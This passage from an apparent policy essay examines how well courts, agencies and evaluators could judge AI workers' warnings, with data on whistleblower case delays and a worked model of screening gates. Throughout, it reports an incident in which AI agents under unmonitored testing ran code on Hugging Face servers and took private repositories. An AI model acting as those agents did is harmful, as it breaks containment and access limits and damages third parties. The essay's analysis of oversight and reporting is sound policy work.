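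Hindsight would matter more for a vaguer warning. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story republished as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The emails now look prophetic, but if the models had stayed contained, they might have looked like ordinary complaints about a schedule.

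To judge the two employees' belief fairly, an adjudicator would need to know what they had seen by the time they wrote. At least one fact supports their belief. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

Under California's SB 53, hindsight could count against even an engineer whose prediction came true. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack, because it fell below the casualty and damage thresholds for incident reports in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. SB 53 sets much the same thresholds for a worker's warning. A judge who knew how little damage the agents did might think an engineer who had feared a catastrophe was exaggerating,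 even though the agents could have done far more harm in a hospital or a power grid.

### Years to a decision, months to the next model

Labor Department investigators have 60 days under the aviation procedure. Across all the whistleblower laws they enforce, investigations took about nine months on average in early 2020, according to the department's inspector general. A hearing and an appeal can each add a year or more. In the years just before the pandemic, investigators found merit in about 2 percent of complaints, although more than a fifth ended in a settlement. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that workers won 3.6 percent of investigations and 6.5 percent of decisions by administrative law judges.

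At the Merit Systems Protection Board, administrative judges aim to decide an appeal within 120 days. But the full board lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases were waiting when it could vote again. It lost its quorum again for about six months in 2025, when mass dismissals of federal staff had more than doubled the usual number of appeals. Advocates counted about three wins for whistleblowers who appealed further, to the Federal Circuit, in more than 200 of its decisions between 1994 and 2012. This record helped persuade Congress to change the law.

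A civil case that goes to trial in federal district court typically takes about three years to get there. In employment discrimination cases, a related kind of claim, plaintiffs won about 15 percent of judgments between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51 percent for plaintiffs in other civil cases.

These rates are poor evidence of how well each body judges. Employers tend to settle the strongest claims, which then don't count as wins, and complaining to the Labor Department is free, so it probably attracts more weak claims than a court does. Several of the figures are also old. But delay is common to all three systems, and a fiercely contested case can take much longer than the average:

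| Worker | Start of the dispute | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| John White, Air Force | 1992 | Lost in the Federal Circuit, 2004 | 12 years |
| Curtis Overall, nuclear plant | Laid off, 1996 | Won at the Labor Department's review board, 2001 | 5 years |
| Teresa Chambers, Park Police | Suspended, December 2003 | Board ordered reinstatement, January 2011 | 7 years |
| Walter Tamosaitis, nuclear waste site | Removed, July 2010 | Settled before trial, August 2015 | 5 years |
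| Karlene Petitt, Delta | Sent for psychiatric evaluation, March 2016 | Review board upheld her win, March 2022 | 6 years |

AI companies release models far faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. S.1792 would make a dismissed tester wait 180 days before going to court. If OpenAI had dismissed a tester for a warning about GPT-5, it would have released both successors before that wait ended. By July 2026, the company was running GPT-5.6 Sol in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

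A retaliation claim will therefore almost never stop the release that the worker was worried about. The model may also be hard to examine by the time of a hearing. An unreleased model ran 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined it. A dismissed worker's lawyer should immediately ask the company in writing to keep the model, the test environment and the logs. Congress could require developers to keep these while a claim is pending, which would cost them little more than storage.

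Delay also makes hindsight bias worse. By 2031, a model from 2026 will probably look weak, and a judge may find it hard to understand why anyone was afraid of it. If the danger was real, there will have been more time for it to become apparent, and a lucky guess will look as wise as a careful warning.

Of those who might assess a concern, only outside experts and screening offices come close to keeping pace with AI development. The charity service Third Opinion may take several weeks, and the Office of Special Counsel has 45 days to review a disclosure. The law's best remedy for delay is temporary reinstatement, but the Labor Department can order it only after the investigation. If that takes nine months, it will usually be too late to return a tester to the same project.

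### Ties to government and industry

Federal judges have life tenure and jurors' service ends with the verdict, so neither group has much to fear from an AI company or the president. Other adjudicators are less protected, and their protection has weakened since 2025. By law, the president could remove a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Cathy Harris, a board member, without giving any such reason. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while Harris's lawsuit continued, and in December 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the president.

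A board member who rules against a federal department can therefore be fired for it. This matters most to government employees who warn about an AI system their own agency uses, since the board hears their claims. Labor Department judges also have less job security now that the Justice Department no longer defends it.

This is likely to affect decisions. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude from the research that judges overreact to anything that makes them accountable, including appeals, reappointment and promotion. However, Guthrie and colleagues found in *The "Hidden Judiciary"* (2009) that administrative law judges, like other judges, decide mostly by intuition, and they considered this a more serious problem than any lack of independence. That comparison was reasonable in 2009, when the judges' jobs were safer, but it may not be now.

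Some critics worry that administrative law judges favour the agency they work for. *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage* examines this at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gained the power in 2010 to move cases from federal court to its own judges. Simply comparing results between the two would be misleading, because the commission chose which cases to move. The worry is weaker for most retaliation claims, because they are between a worker and a company, and the Labor Department doesn't benefit from either winning. It would be much stronger if the dispute were over a model the government badly wanted to use.

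CAISI has closer ties to the industry than any court does. It is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. The department renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" and describing CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its first voluntary agreements with developers, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. Its staff also answer to a Secretary of Commerce whom the president can dismiss at any time.

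None of this proves that CAISI would soften a finding. The UK AI Security Institute also belongs to a government department that wants AI investment and relies on voluntary access, yet it disagreed with Anthropic over the Mythos 5 incident. A worker would still be wise to consider what CAISI might lose by agreeing with them.

Private evaluators don't answer to a minister, but a company can still control what they see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three respected researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Jackson and Ford give the company credit for this but describe severe limits on the investigation. The three had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. They needed Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. They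 could not use the unreleased model that ran most of the agents, and OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

Some of the best grounds for the imaginary engineer's concern were signs that staff noticed in late May, a month before those eighteen days began. An honest report covering only those days could have missed this evidence that the concern was reasonable.

Companies can also control who talks to the investigators. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Another, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing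 her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked.

OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. The three deny leaking to the press or doing anything improper with METR. The public facts don't show who is right, but they show the risk an employee takes by talking to METR. Even under S.1792, an employee who told METR about a danger might have no legal protection.

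A court can order a company to hand over documents and produce witnesses, and can punish a refusal. This power is the main advantage courts have over CAISI and private evaluators, and it matters to a worker at least as much as the evaluators' honesty.

### Two hundred concerns

Even an independent and fast screening body will make mistakes. Suppose AI workers bring it 200 concerns, of which 20 are about serious dangers. If it passes 80 percent of the serious concerns and 20 percent of the rest, it will pass 52 concerns, of which 16 are serious, and stop 4 serious ones.

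Screening helps an office decide what to investigate first, because it raises the share of serious concerns from one in ten to nearly one in three. If a second reviewer, whose mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, reread all the rejected concerns, they would pass about three of the four serious ones, along with about 29 that are not serious. In practice they would catch fewer of the serious ones, because two specialists with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

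If workers had to pass the same screen to get legal protection, it would do much more harm than those four mistakes suggest, because the law protects reasonable beliefs even when they are mistaken. Suppose all 20 serious concerns were reasonable, as were half of the other 180, for a total of 110. If the screen passes reasonable mistakes no more often than baseless ones, it passes 34 of the 110. The other 76 workers would be unprotected even though they had good grounds for speaking up.

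The screen's result is also weak evidence of whether a concern was reasonable. Before screening, 55 percent of the concerns were reasonable, compared with 51 percent of the 148 that the screen rejects. An adjudicator who learned of a rejection would learn almost nothing about whether the worker's belief was reasonable, although the chance that the danger was real would have fallen from 10 percent to about 3. Even if the screen passed 30 percent of the reasonable mistakes and only 10 percent of the baseless concerns, 45 percent of the rejected concerns would be reasonable.

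A gate also affects who comes forward, since workers who expect a rejection to cost them their protection may say nothing. Everything depends on which workers those are:

| Who stays silent | Concerns received | Serious concerns passed | Other concerns passed | Serious concerns lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| A quarter of all workers | 150 | 12 | 27 | 8 |
| Half of those whose concern is not serious | 110 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
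| Half of those whose concern is serious | 190 | 8 | 36 | 12 |

The third row shows a gate at its best. Workers with weak concerns give up, so the office has much less to read and loses no additional serious concerns. A company would say that this is the purpose of a gate. But it works only if workers can tell in advance how serious their concerns are, and many in AIWI's survey doubted that they could. If the most knowledgeable people are also the most hesitant, the fourth row is more realistic.

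Beri and Baker examined 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases covered 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 17 to 20 of them, and at least six whistleblowers unjustly lost their jobs. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 12. Either number could be as high as 25, because the sources were often unclear about what had deterred the whistleblower.

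A gate would probably strengthen both deterrents. It would leave rejected workers open to retaliation, and every published rejection would give others a reason to think reporting is pointless. But the study can't show how large the effect would be, because it includes only people who reported and not those who stayed silent. Its cases, including that of Tamosaitis, are also famous ones that mostly ended in exposure of the wrongdoing. Retaliation may be more common in them than in ordinary cases, because a public fight helped make them famous. The quarter in the second row is therefore an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI workers.

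The same cases suggest that rejection often doesn't end the matter. Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 25 had gone to someone outside by the end. A worker whose concern is rejected at a gate may also take it to a journalist, whom S.1792 does not list as a protected recipient. The company would then face publicity that an official channel might have avoided, and the worker would have no protection. If the screen only decided what the office investigated first, the worker would still be protected for the original report and would have less reason to go to the press.
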